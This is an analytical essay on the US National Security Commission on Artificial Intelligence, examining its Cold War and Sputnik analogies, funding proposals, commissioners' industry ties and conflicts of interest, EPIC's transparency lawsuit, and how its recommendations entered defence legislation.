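Americans could reasonably conclude from Sputnik that the Soviet Union had a working long-range rocket, but they had no grounds for thinking that it had many or that Soviet science was ahead in general. A US Army team could probably have orbited a satellite in 1956, but the Eisenhower administration had given the task to a slower Navy programme. After Sputnik, the administration let the Army team try, and it orbited a satellite within four months. President Eisenhower met his defence and science officials almost immediately after Sputnik's launch. According to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, they were worried about growing competition in high technology but did not think the Soviets had made a great scientific advance.

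Eisenhower could not calm the public. In November 1957 a panel of outside experts, the Gaither committee, warned him that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Democrats accused the administration of allowing a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the estimates, but the flights were secret and had covered only part of the Soviet Union.

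Within weeks of Kennedy taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. Satellite photographs had settled the question by September 1961, when the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States. Congress was by then paying for a large missile force. Historians cite the resulting American lead as one reason Nikita Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

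The Nation accused the commissioners of using "Cold War shibboleths", beginning with a new weapons gap in which China replaces the Soviet Union. The charge is not quite accurate, because believers in the missile gap thought the United States had fallen behind or soon would, whereas the commissioners wrote in 2021 that it was generally ahead of China but losing its lead. The two groups reasoned similarly, however. The analysts of 1958 estimated what the Soviet Union could build and treated this as a guide to what it would build. The commissioners similarly used China's plans and its output of research papers to forecast that it could lead within a decade. The AI forecast is harder to correct, because analysts can count missile launchers in satellite images but have no comparable way to measure a lead in AI.

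### Research money

The commission's claim about "pre-Sputnik levels" of federal research spending is accurate, and even understated, because spending was a smaller share of national income in 2017 than it was four years before Sputnik. An endnote in the interim report gives the share as 0.72 per cent in 1953, 1.3 per cent in 1957, 1.86 per cent at its peak in 1964 and 0.61 per cent in 2017.

The same figures weaken the story that Sputnik woke the country up. The share rose by 0.58 percentage points in the four years before the launch and by 0.56 points in the seven years after it. The government was already spending heavily on missiles, aircraft and nuclear research, and Sputnik helped to prolong a rise that was well under way. (An endnote to the commission's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* has NSCAI placing the peak "above 2% in the 1970s", which cannot be squared with the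 earlier endnote and would fit the story of Sputnik and the moon landing much less well.)

Research spending was a smaller share of national income in 2017 than in 1957, but it was nearly three times as large after inflation because the economy was about six times as large. The commissioners could reasonably reply that research money mostly pays for salaries, which rise as a country grows richer. They could also reply that they were concerned with effort relative to China's, but neither point makes 1957 a useful baseline.

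Sputnik had a clearer effect on basic research, which has no immediate use. According to American Heritage, spending on basic research grew from 0.12 per cent of national output in 1953 to 0.38 per cent in 1968. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of this work at universities, more than tripled in the year after the launch. This increase in funding is a better precedent for what the commissioners wanted, since they thought companies would neglect research with no quick return.

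### The triangular alliance

The commissioners dated the alliance of government, universities and companies to the early Cold War, but it began during the Second World War, when the engineer Vannevar Bush ran a federal office that paid universities and companies to develop radar and other military technology. The Cold War made such arrangements permanent. The commissioners credited the alliance with stealth aircraft and satellite navigation, and with the internet and advanced microchips, which helped create the commercial technology industry.

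The history of AI offers good evidence for the value of public money. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) traces several lines of AI research to federal grants. Air Force money supported Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who in 1956 created what the report calls the first successful AI program. The Pentagon's research agency paid for Shakey, an early robot that could find its own way around. In the 1990s, when interest in AI had slumped, the National Science Foundation kept funding Andrew Barto's research on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by pursuing rewards. The report also cites a study that traced 82 per cent of the algorithms in use to federally funded universities and non-profit bodies, and 18 per cent to private companies.

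This is strong evidence that a government can sustain a field until companies find a use for it. It is less clear whether the old alliance would work for AI today, because the government once had influence as a customer as well as a funder. In the early 1960s missile and space programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that American firms produced. An agency that is both the main funder and the main customer can largely decide what an industry makes. By 2019, according to another endnote, the five largest American technology companies together spent more on research and development than the Pentagon did.

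The commissioners described a "reversal of the Cold War paradigm". During the Cold War, the government developed technology that companies later sold, and now it tries to adapt what companies have already built. In their example, an AI application takes two weeks to write, but officials might then need six months to approve the sharing of data and up to another year to let the program run on an existing network. Larger research grants would not shorten that delay, so the commission also asked for changes in how the government buys software.

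The commissioners' best argument for the grants is that companies have little reason to do some of the research the military may need. Soldiers may need AI that learns from very few examples, runs without a reliable connection and withstands deliberate attempts to deceive it. A company that sells software to shops and offices has less need for these abilities. This argument justifies public research on particular problems, which is a narrower programme than rebuilding the alliance of the 1950s.

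### The education act of 1958

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* describes the National Defense Education Act as a response to Sputnik that "helped America win the Space Race". The commission's January draft had gone further and credited the act with "an important role in America's victory in the Cold War".

The act's supporters had wanted federal aid for education before Sputnik, and Carl Elliott, a congressman from Alabama, was already holding hearings on education legislation when the satellite went up. Mary Jolley, who was working with him, recalled in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott called her home from a trip, telling her, "This is our chance to do something." Earlier bills for federal aid to schools had failed, partly because of disputes over racial segregation,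 church schools and local control. Elliott and his Senate ally Lister Hill realised that people now feared the Soviets more than they feared federal interference in education. Sputnik gave them the votes they needed, and the bill they drafted passed with support from both parties less than a year after the launch.

The commissioners also gave the act too much credit. They noted that college enrolment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970, and wrote that the act made attendance possible for many of these students. But the large generation born after 1945 began to reach college age in the mid-1960s, Congress passed a broader programme of student aid in 1965, and young men could postpone military service in Vietnam by staying in college. Many of the engineers who designed the moon rockets had finished their degrees before 1958, too early for the act to have helped them. The commissioners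 also wrongly wrote that the money went "toward decreasing student loans", when the act created a large federal programme to provide them.

The proposed successor had a more specific purpose, to fund study in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Over five years it would pay for 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions in these fields. Undergraduates would receive $40,000 a year on top of tuition, room and board, and doctoral students $70,000. The commissioners put the cost at $7.2 billion, compared with the little over $1 billion (roughly $9 billion in 2021 money) that the original act authorised. They also wanted after-school and summer classes, and in *The Talent Competition* they asked Congress to direct help to school districts short of money.

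Of the five borrowings, this one depends least on China resembling the Soviet Union. The commission reports that American employers had 433,116 open computer science jobs in 2019, while universities produced 71,226 new computer scientists. Those numbers may exaggerate the shortage, since employers can also hire people who are not new graduates, but they would be a reason to train more people even if the United States had no rival.

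### A council and a window

Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States had built the National Security Council "to confront the challenges of the post–World War II era" and now needed an equivalent for technology. The new council would bring together cabinet secretaries and White House officials and settle disputes between security, economic and scientific interests. The vice president would chair it, and a new presidential assistant would run it day to day.

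The comparison makes the proposal sound more important than it was. The president chairs the National Security Council, and the new body would have left that council and the other White House councils in place. It more closely resembles the National Economic Council, which President Clinton established by executive order in 1993, after the Cold War, to coordinate economic policy, and the space council, which Congress created in 1958 and the vice president chaired from 1961. President Nixon abolished the space council in 1973, which suggests that such bodies matter for as long as a president wants them to.

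Schmidt and Work also cited a precedent from the same decade to defend the cost of their plans. They wrote that in 1956 Eisenhower, a fiscally conservative Republican, had joined a Democratic Congress in committing $10 billion to the interstate highways, or $96 billion in today's money. (The 1956 law in fact authorised about $25 billion over 13 years.) Congress named the network the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways. The word "defense" helped win support for a largely civilian programme, as it did for the education act two years later, and the commissioners were attempting something similar with AI.

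The "window of vulnerability" comes from an argument made in the late 1970s by Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, and other critics of arms control. They argued that Soviet missiles would soon be numerous and accurate enough to destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. In their view, a president who had lost those missiles would have to choose between giving in and attacking Soviet cities, which would lead to Soviet attacks on American cities. The "window" was the period before new American weapons could remove the danger. Ronald Reagan took up the idea in his 1980 campaign. In 1983 a commission he had appointed, chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, advised against judging the vulnerability of the silos in isolation, because the Soviet Union could not be confident of destroying the submarines and bombers as well.

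It is unclear whether the AI commissioners meant to recall any of this. Work had spent decades in the armed forces and defence planning and must have known the phrase, but by 2021 it was ordinary defence vocabulary. In the January draft the commissioners wrote of "a moment of strategic vulnerability" and, a few lines later, of "a window to make the changes", and they may simply have combined the two phrases. Either way, they used the phrase less precisely than Nitze, who had in mind a particular weapon, a rough period of danger and a remedy. The commissioners named no event that would close the window, so a reader cannot tell when the danger would be over.

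### Rejecting a comparison and using it anyway

The commissioners opened the executive summary of their final report with the words "No comfortable historical reference" and wrote that the race for AI "is not like the space race to the moon". In their 2019 interim report, they had written that AI "is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project", the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. But they had also cited the Apollo moon programme there as proof that the government "knows how to infuse resources into audacious technology projects".

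These statements are compatible because an analogy can serve as a description or as a precedent. Using Apollo as a description means claiming that the AI contest works like the race to the moon, with one goal, one government agency in charge and an obvious finish. The commissioners rightly rejected that claim. But citing Apollo as a precedent means claiming only that the government once paid for something large and difficult and succeeded, which can be true however different AI is from a rocket.

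A precedent supports a policy today only if the conditions that made the earlier policy work still hold. Scholarships produced more scientists in the 1960s because able students lacked money, and many still do. Cold War research contracts gave the government technology a generation ahead of its rivals' partly because the government was the main buyer, which it is not for AI. The commissioners' own remark that the flow of technology has reversed therefore weakens the precedent of the triangular alliance but not that of the education act.

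Urgency is the hardest part of the Cold War example to reproduce. Elliott got his bill through because voters feared the Soviet Union as a deadly enemy. In the January draft, the commissioners admitted that they had no such help and wrote that, without "an impetus like a major war or terrorist attack", change would need strong leadership. References to Sputnik could partly make up for the lack of a shock by reminding members of Congress that their predecessors had once acted quickly. But the reminder works only if members think the present danger is similar, and the commissioners had disclaimed that comparison.

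The commission could have argued for most of its programme without drawing on the Cold War. In the same month CNAS (2021), the think tank where Work had described his offset strategy six years earlier, published a national technology strategy with four aims: to promote American competitiveness, protect key advantages, work with allies and revise the plan as conditions changed. Each aim can be defended with evidence about the present.

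### Is it a new Cold War?

These borrowings are part of a wider argument about whether the United States and China are in a new Cold War. Schmidt rejected the idea when the commission approved its final report. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) quotes him as saying "We don't have to have a cold war" and "We do need to be competitive."

The Special Competitive Studies Project, which he founded to continue the commission's work and went on to chair, came much closer to making the comparison. It modelled a strategy paper, *Vision for Competitiveness*, on NSC-68, the secret 1950 report, written mainly by Nitze, that called for a large military build-up and worldwide containment of the Soviet Union. *Vision for Competitiveness* notes that NSC-68 portrayed a world "split between two irreconcilable ideologies", says it takes inspiration from the report's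 "purpose, clarity, and structure", and calls the present rivalry "existential". That last word suggests that the paper borrowed some of NSC-68's view of the enemy as well as its structure.

The historians Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis offered a more careful defence of the comparison in Foreign Affairs in 2021. They thought the United States and China were in a cold war, meaning a long rivalry between powers that stops short of general war, but that it would not simply repeat the Cold War of 1945 to 1991. Like the Cold War, this rivalry is likely to last for decades. It is between a one-party communist state and a democracy, both with nuclear weapons, and a crisis over Taiwan could lead to war, as one over Berlin could have. Some institutions also look alike. *Mapping the National Security Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares China's military-civil fusion with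 the way the Soviet Union integrated civilian and defence technology.

The same analysts point out that China has a mixed state and market economy and still benefits from foreign trade. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, who also wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2021, considered such differences decisive. He argued that the Cold War had three features now missing: a worldwide ideological struggle, separate economic blocs and opposing alliance systems. China trades heavily with most American allies, so they would be reluctant to join a bloc against it.

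Trade is the plainest difference between the Cold War and the rivalry with China. The United States exchanged more than $500 billion of goods with China in 2020, while its trade with the Soviet Union never exceeded a few billion dollars a year. In *Managing National Security*, Deutch and Fedor ask how the United States can keep the gains from trade while becoming less vulnerable to coercion through critical supply chains. American officials rarely had to ask this about the Soviet Union, because the United States bought so little from it.

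Research ties differ just as much from those of the Cold War. Soviet scientists could seldom leave their country. The commissioners cited a count of about 2,800 Chinese participants in NeurIPS, the AI conference, between 2009 and 2018, roughly three-quarters of whom were working outside China. Google and Microsoft had opened research centres inside China, partly to hire people there. The commissioners thought that more generous visas would force Beijing either to lose more of its experts or to stop them from studying abroad. No Cold War president could use immigration in this way on such a scale. The measure would fail if Americans came to treat Chinese researchers as they once treated suspected communists, as The Nation warned they might.

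Finally, much of AI is harder to keep from a rival than Cold War weapons were. Missiles and warheads were expensive and secret, and governments owned them. Companies develop most AI, and many publish their methods or release their models for anyone to use. Intelligence officers could keep some Soviet engineers from learning how an American missile guidance system worked, but nobody can keep a published algorithm secret. Advanced chips are easier to control, which is one reason American policy later concentrated on them.

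Brands and Gaddis have good reason to expect a long and dangerous rivalry, and planners worried about Taiwan can learn from Berlin. The critics' argument is stronger on technology, because companies build AI under conditions of trade, shared research and private ownership, and the Soviet example offers little guidance on any of the three.

### From AlphaGo to DeepSeek

Americans invoked Sputnik in debates about other national problems long before they applied the comparison to AI. Craig Barrett, the chairman of the chipmaker Intel, told Education Week (2007) that the country faced "a slow, creeping crisis" over mathematics and science. "We're not going to see another Sputnik," he said, and this made the public harder to persuade. President Obama used the phrase "our Sputnik moment" in his 2011 State of the Union address to ask for investment in education, renewable energy, biomedical science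 and information technology, as Remington recalls in *Why America Needs Another "Sputnik Moment" to Tackle National Challenges*.

The first Sputnik moment in AI happened in Asia. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. Within days South Korea's government announced a fund of about $860 million for AI. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and two months later China published its national AI plan. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's business in China, described AlphaGo's victories as China's Sputnik moment in *AI Superpowers* (2018), which the commissioners listed among their sources. The timing suggests that the victories influenced the plan, but governments seldom write national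 plans because of a game, and Chinese officials had been promoting the AI industry before the match in Wuzhen.

In this version of the Sputnik comparison, a Western company took the place of the Soviet Union. By November 2017 Robert Work had reversed it, treating China's plan as the shock and the United States as the country that had to respond. The commissioners used both versions in their January 2021 draft, writing that the Go match had "shocked other nations into action" while Americans had reacted with much less alarm. Either government could therefore use the comparison to describe the other's progress.

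The comparison returned in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. R1 performed about as well on several mathematics and programming tests as o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek also reported a low training cost for the model it had built R1 from. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips.

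Others quickly used the news to promote older causes, as Elliott had done in 1957. *A Sputnik Moment for America's Schools* (2025), an article by the advocacy group Independent Women, quotes the businessman and Republican politician Vivek Ramaswamy: "We don't need to freak out; we just need to wake up." A few days later, national tests showed that 13- and 14-year-olds' reading skills were at their lowest in the exam's three decades, and the group used DeepSeek and the space race to argue for changes in schools. DeepSeek had not caused the low scores, but it made people more willing to listen to that argument.

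Like Sputnik, R1 was good evidence that a rival had reached a high technical level, but not that the rival was ahead. DeepSeek had come close to American companies' best public work, using chips that Nvidia designed. After Sputnik's launch in 1957, Americans had to build their own satellite, but DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, and within ten days Microsoft was offering it to customers.

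## Who wrote the reports and who gains from the framing

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence with senior executives of Oracle, Amazon and Google, and together they helped write the American case for a contest with China. All four companies sell computing services to the government, so they stood to gain if Congress accepted the commission's advice to buy more AI and buy it faster. Microsoft later offered customers a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, within days of its release. Critics argue that technology companies use the Chinese threat to win contracts and fend off regulation.

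### The commissioners

Congress gave 12 of the 15 appointments to the chairs and senior minority members of six of its committees. The defense secretary made two and the commerce secretary one. The table combines NSCAI's list of nominations with the posts given in NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*.

| Commissioner | Position | Nominated by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive, Google | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
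| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | AI researcher, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications commissioner | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
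| Ken Ford | Chief executive, Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners (venture capital) | Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary |
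| William Mark | Head of computing research, SRI International | James Mattis, defense secretary |
| Jason Matheny | Director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of defense | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of AI, Google Cloud | James Mattis, defense secretary |

Serving executives of the four big companies held four seats on the commission. Schmidt, who still owned a large stake in Google's parent company, brought the total to a third of the members. Several others had ties to the defence business. Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for American intelligence agencies, and Louie had been its first chief executive. McFarland was a director of the contractor SAIC and advised Raytheon's missile division. Work had joined Raytheon's board in 2017, after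 leaving the Pentagon, although his official biography omits the board seat.

Both parties in Congress nominated technology executives, so the companies did not owe their seats to either party alone. The commissioners knew a great deal about software, procurement and intelligence, but China does not appear in any of their 15 biographies. The commission relied on its staff, briefings and outside advisers for knowledge of China.

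### The rules on conflicts of interest

Schmidt and many of the commission's staff were "special government employees", according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates large technology companies. Special government employees work for the government temporarily or part-time and can generally keep their other jobs and investments.

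The same basic rules apply across the government. NOAA's *2022 Summary of Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2022), the national weather and oceans agency's guide for its own advisers, explains that they may not even give advice on a matter in which they, their close family or their employer have a financial interest. Most advisers report their holdings on a confidential form, as NOAA (2026) tells its new members. But agencies often waive the rule for members of advisory committees. The law also applies to particular matters, such as a contract or a rule for one industry, so it can leave out broad advice on national policy. A commissioner could probably recommend billions of dollars for AI research while owning shares in AI companies.

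Schmidt or organisations linked to him made more than 50 AI investments while he chaired the commission, according to a CNBC investigation reposted by Newsio (2022). The disclosure form he filed with the commission ran to 38 pages, whereas such forms are usually about a dozen pages long (EPIC, 2021). The commission's final report praised Covariant, a robotics start-up backed by a venture fund linked to Schmidt, according to a news story in the Sherbrooke Record. The story cited no evidence that he had broken any law or ethics rule, but Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, called the investments "absolutely a conflict of interest". The rules permit many such conflicts as long as the adviser reports them.

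In 2019 Schmidt's family foundation put almost $17 million into a feeder fund for the Chinese investment firm Hillhouse Capital, which owned stakes in many Chinese AI companies. Two years later the commissioners cited Hillhouse, a "$60 billion behemoth", as an example of what the United States was up against. The Tech Transparency Project also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt's private venture asked commission staff whom he might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to Beijing. The staff agreed to help, which may have broken the rule against using government time for private purposes.

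These findings make Schmidt look careless about the line between public and private business, but they fit badly with the idea that he talked up the Chinese threat for profit, because an investor in Chinese AI companies loses money if Washington cuts those companies off. According to a summary from Tsinghua University, Schmidt told a former Chinese deputy foreign minister on that trip, two weeks after the interim report came out, that the United States should treat China as a competitor and not as an enemy. The commission was taking much the same position in its public writing.

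### EPIC's lawsuit

Much of what outsiders know about the commission's internal work comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. In February 2019 EPIC asked the Pentagon for the commission's minutes, drafts and working papers, and for access to its meetings. In September it sent a similar request to the commission. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private. EPIC sued on 27 September.

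The government argued that the commission only gave advice, so it was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Congress had created the commission as an "independent establishment" in the executive branch, and the act covers any establishment in that branch. In the same defence law, Congress had set up a separate commission on cyberspace and explicitly exempted it from the act, which showed that the lack of an exemption for the AI commission was deliberate.

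The commission next argued that a body covered by this act could not also be covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to meet in public. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that it could. According to EPIC's history of the case, he reasoned that this act applies to existing records and the Advisory Committee Act to future meetings. The commission held its first public plenary on 20 July 2020, and the two sides settled a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

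In its final report, NSCAI wrote that it "has been committed to transparency" and listed five public sessions, about 15 hours of discussion and more than 2,500 released pages. The report did not mention that a judge had ordered the commission to open its meetings. The commissioners had already agreed on the seven principles and published the interim report while meeting in private, so the order came too late for the public to watch them settle their basic approach.

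The commission released its records to EPIC in 14 batches, with many names blacked out. In one of the most useful emails that EPIC (2021) published, from August 2019, Schmidt commented on a draft "beliefs document" that the staff wanted to use as the foundation for the interim report. He wrote that some of the most innovative uses of AI would appear first in China "due to lack of regulations and a large and forgiving startup market". But he also objected that the draft understated American strength in genomics, and he argued at length that the benefits of admitting foreign students outweighed the leaks. He probably believed these positions, since he also took them in public and was writing to colleagues before anyone had ordered the commission to release its emails.

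Other emails show staff preparing a footnote on the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. One staff member had written that the law hurt European technology companies, citing a working paper that linked it to a fall of about a quarter in the number of venture capital deals relative to the United States. This supports the charge that the commission was sceptical of privacy regulation, though the staff were comparing the United States with Europe, not with China.

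### The slide deck of May 2019

The best-known document in the release is NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), a presentation of more than 100 slides. It divides the life of a technology into creation, adoption and iteration. It argues that the United States still leads in creation, but that China adopts new products faster because it has fewer old systems to replace, a huge market and a supportive government. With so many users, Chinese companies can then improve a product until they overtake its inventors.

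Surveillance is the main example of government support in the slides. "Mass surveillance is a killer application for deep learning," one slide reads. A killer application is a use so attractive that it sells the technology behind it. Facial recognition software is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy, so once the police have paid for development, a company can sell the same system cheaply to offices, shops and foreign governments. The slides value two firms that had grown this way, SenseTime and Yitu, at $4.5 billion and $2.4 billion. Another slide describes how Alibaba used city cameras to time traffic lights, reportedly cutting ambulance arrival times by half in pilot areas.

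EPIC (2020) announced the find under a headline about "mass surveillance" and "streets carpeted with cameras". In context, these phrases describe how Chinese companies make money, though readers could easily take them as recommendations. The author does seem to envy China's speed, complaining that American medical AI is "mired" in privacy rules and drug-agency approval, and contrasting Chinese executives' pride in government work with the controversy over it in Silicon Valley. But the author also asks how China's system could become "draconian", calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI, and says it is too soon to tell whether China's plans will succeed.

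The title page reads "NSCAI Presentation" and names no author, though inside the author writes of "my predictions". Several slides contain the kind of short internal links that Google employees use, and on one the author warns of "user journeys that never touch Google". Someone at Google therefore probably wrote at least part of the deck for colleagues, and it later reached the commission. If so, the deck shows how easily one company's view of the market could become briefing material for a government body. That wouldn't mean Google sent the slides as lobbying, and the slides don't show whether the commissioners agreed with them or read them all.

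The commissioners plainly did not follow the deck on social credit. Several of its slides correct the Western picture of a single score that decides each citizen's life, and explain that the notorious national blacklist is for people who disobey court orders. The commissioners had this correction in their files and sceptical articles in their endnotes, but they still repeated much of that picture in the interim report six months later.

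### China as an argument against regulation

Most of the evidence that technology executives use China to argue against regulation is public. Vanian (2020) reported that the Republican congressman Will Hurd thought breaking up big American companies was no way to out-compete China, and that Schmidt agreed. In December 2021, two months after the commission closed, Schmidt suggested waiting "until something bad happens" before regulating AI, because China was not holding its own companies back. When technologists called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, he said it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023).

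In early 2025 the White House invited comments for a national AI plan, and companies made the same argument in writing. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Both companies asked for federal law to override state AI rules, broad rights to train models on copyrighted work, and faster government adoption of AI. OpenAI justified the copyright request by arguing that Americans would lose the race if only Chinese developers had free access to data.

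Abiri argues that race talk weakens regulation, and concludes that the framing survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The copyright request is good evidence for the claim about companies. Whether an AI company should pay a novelist is an old kind of commercial dispute, and the company has an obvious reason to present it as a matter of national security.

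In the submissions, companies also used the same rivalry to support different policies. Google complained that export controls burdened American cloud providers too heavily. Anthropic, another AI developer, asked for stricter controls and for government testing of powerful models. Each could say it was helping the United States stay ahead of China, so even a reader who accepts that the rivalry is real still has to judge each request separately.

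AI policy has also raised questions of personal interest at the White House. David Sacks, a technology investor, became its AI adviser in 2025, and that December President Trump signed an order meant to undo some of the more than 100 state laws on AI. Sacks told critics that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of holdings at a personal loss and that the ethics office had approved his waivers (Michigan Public, 2025). The waivers were public, so outsiders could at least examine them.

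### What can be said for the commissioners

Congress had good reason to look to industry. By 2019 companies were building the most advanced AI systems, and few officials had run anything comparable. The federal ethics office, quoted by Public Citizen, accepts that such advisers, recruited for their expertise, often have "substantial outside activities and financial interests". Still, Congress could have heard the executives as witnesses and given their seats to people with less at stake. Expertise in cloud computing also does not qualify anyone to judge the Chinese government's intentions.

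The commissioners recommended safeguards as well as spending. They called for risk assessments before agencies use AI systems, independent auditing, more power for the federal privacy and civil liberties board, and a task force to propose legal limits. EPIC objected that the commission proposed no binding limits itself and so was trying to "kick the can down the road". Because the safeguards concern the government's own use of AI, they are better evidence against the accusation that the commissioners ignored civil liberties than against the accusation that they went easy on companies.

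The commissioners have a better defense in the history of the framing, which predates the commission. Work described great power competition, and AI as a way to win it, in 2015, when he was a Pentagon official. Technology companies found the framing useful, but they did not invent it. VentureBeat reported that Jassy spoke of "meaningful urgency" at the meeting that approved the final report. Amazon stood to sell more computing if Congress agreed, but that does not settle whether the urgency was real. A speaker's financial interest matters most when readers have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can read China's published plans, so it hardly matters who cites them. But there was little evidence in 2021 that the first country to apply AI would gain a lasting advantage, so it is fair to note that the people making that claim sold the technology a country would need to be first.

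### After the commission

The commission's mandate ended in October 2021, but its members stayed involved in the subject. Jassy had become chief executive of Amazon that summer. Soon after the final report, Matheny joined the Biden White House to work on technology and national security, and he later became president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the Pentagon. Schmidt put money and time into military technology and in 2025 co-wrote a paper on deterrence between states developing superintelligence.

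Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021 as a programme of his family's foundation. It hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. Its model was a 1950s Rockefeller project directed by Henry Kissinger, and Bajraktari said that Schmidt and Kissinger liked that project's "focus on a competitor". The Tech Transparency Project points out that the foundation still held its stake in the Hillhouse fund, so money from Chinese AI companies might indirectly fund warnings about them. This is possible, but the stake was worth about $16 million, and Schmidt's project has shown those companies no favour.

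EPIC calls the project a "privatized version" of the commission. Congress did not appoint the project's leaders. The two laws that opened the commission's files and meetings to the public do not apply to a private foundation, so outsiders have no legal right to see the drafts and emails behind the project's publications.

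## How the framing reached budgets, agencies and export controls

In October 2020 NSCAI sent Congress 66 recommendations, about 20 pages of draft legislation and a chart of the proposals' costs. Congressional aides could copy the draft wording into bills. The commission also knew the people who write such bills, because leaders of six congressional committees had appointed most of its members. In NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Ylli Bajraktari recalled that members of Congress and their staff had "worked closely with us", and that federal agencies had lent the commission civilian and military personnel.

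The framing usually entered law through the annual defence authorization act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills in Congress, which is why members attach so many provisions to it. They count nearly two dozen on AI in the act for fiscal 2026.

Lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defense act for fiscal 2021 before the final report was out, its former spokesperson Tara Rigler told The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021). They ranged from testing recruits' computational thinking to funding civilian AI research. Schmidt previewed the final report in testimony to Congress a week before its release, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021). Bajraktari told Defense Daily that the commission would spend its last six months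 getting proposals into the next defense act. The fiscal 2022 act also required the defense secretary to report at least once a year on what the Pentagon was doing about the commission's recommendations, according to AGORA's database entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, but it did not require the Pentagon to adopt them.

Such tallies exaggerate a commission's influence, because several bodies made similar recommendations. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created in the same 2018 law, counted 25 of its recommendations in the fiscal 2021 act. Rigler credited the AI commission with a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department, but the cyberspace commission had asked for one too. The *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023), from Rep. Moulton's office, also lists 14 of the 55 recommendations by a House task force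 on the future of defence as fully or nearly carried out, 34 as started or partly done and 7 as stalled.

The commission's influence is easiest to see in small administrative changes that few others were lobbying for, since the larger proposals had more sponsors and more opponents. In 2020 the commissioners asked for the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, and within a year Congress put the center under the deputy secretary.

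### Research money and computing

The commissioners wanted Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The government had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020, and the Trump administration had asked for $1.5 billion for the following year. NSCAI's *Chapter 11* compared the $32 billion target with federal spending on biomedical research; the National Institutes of Health had $41 billion in 2020.

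Under the commission's schedule, spending would have reached $16 billion in fiscal 2025. It reached about $3.3 billion, a fifth of that, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. Analysts at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, found that spending had stayed near that level for four years, even though Congress approved large increases for research in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

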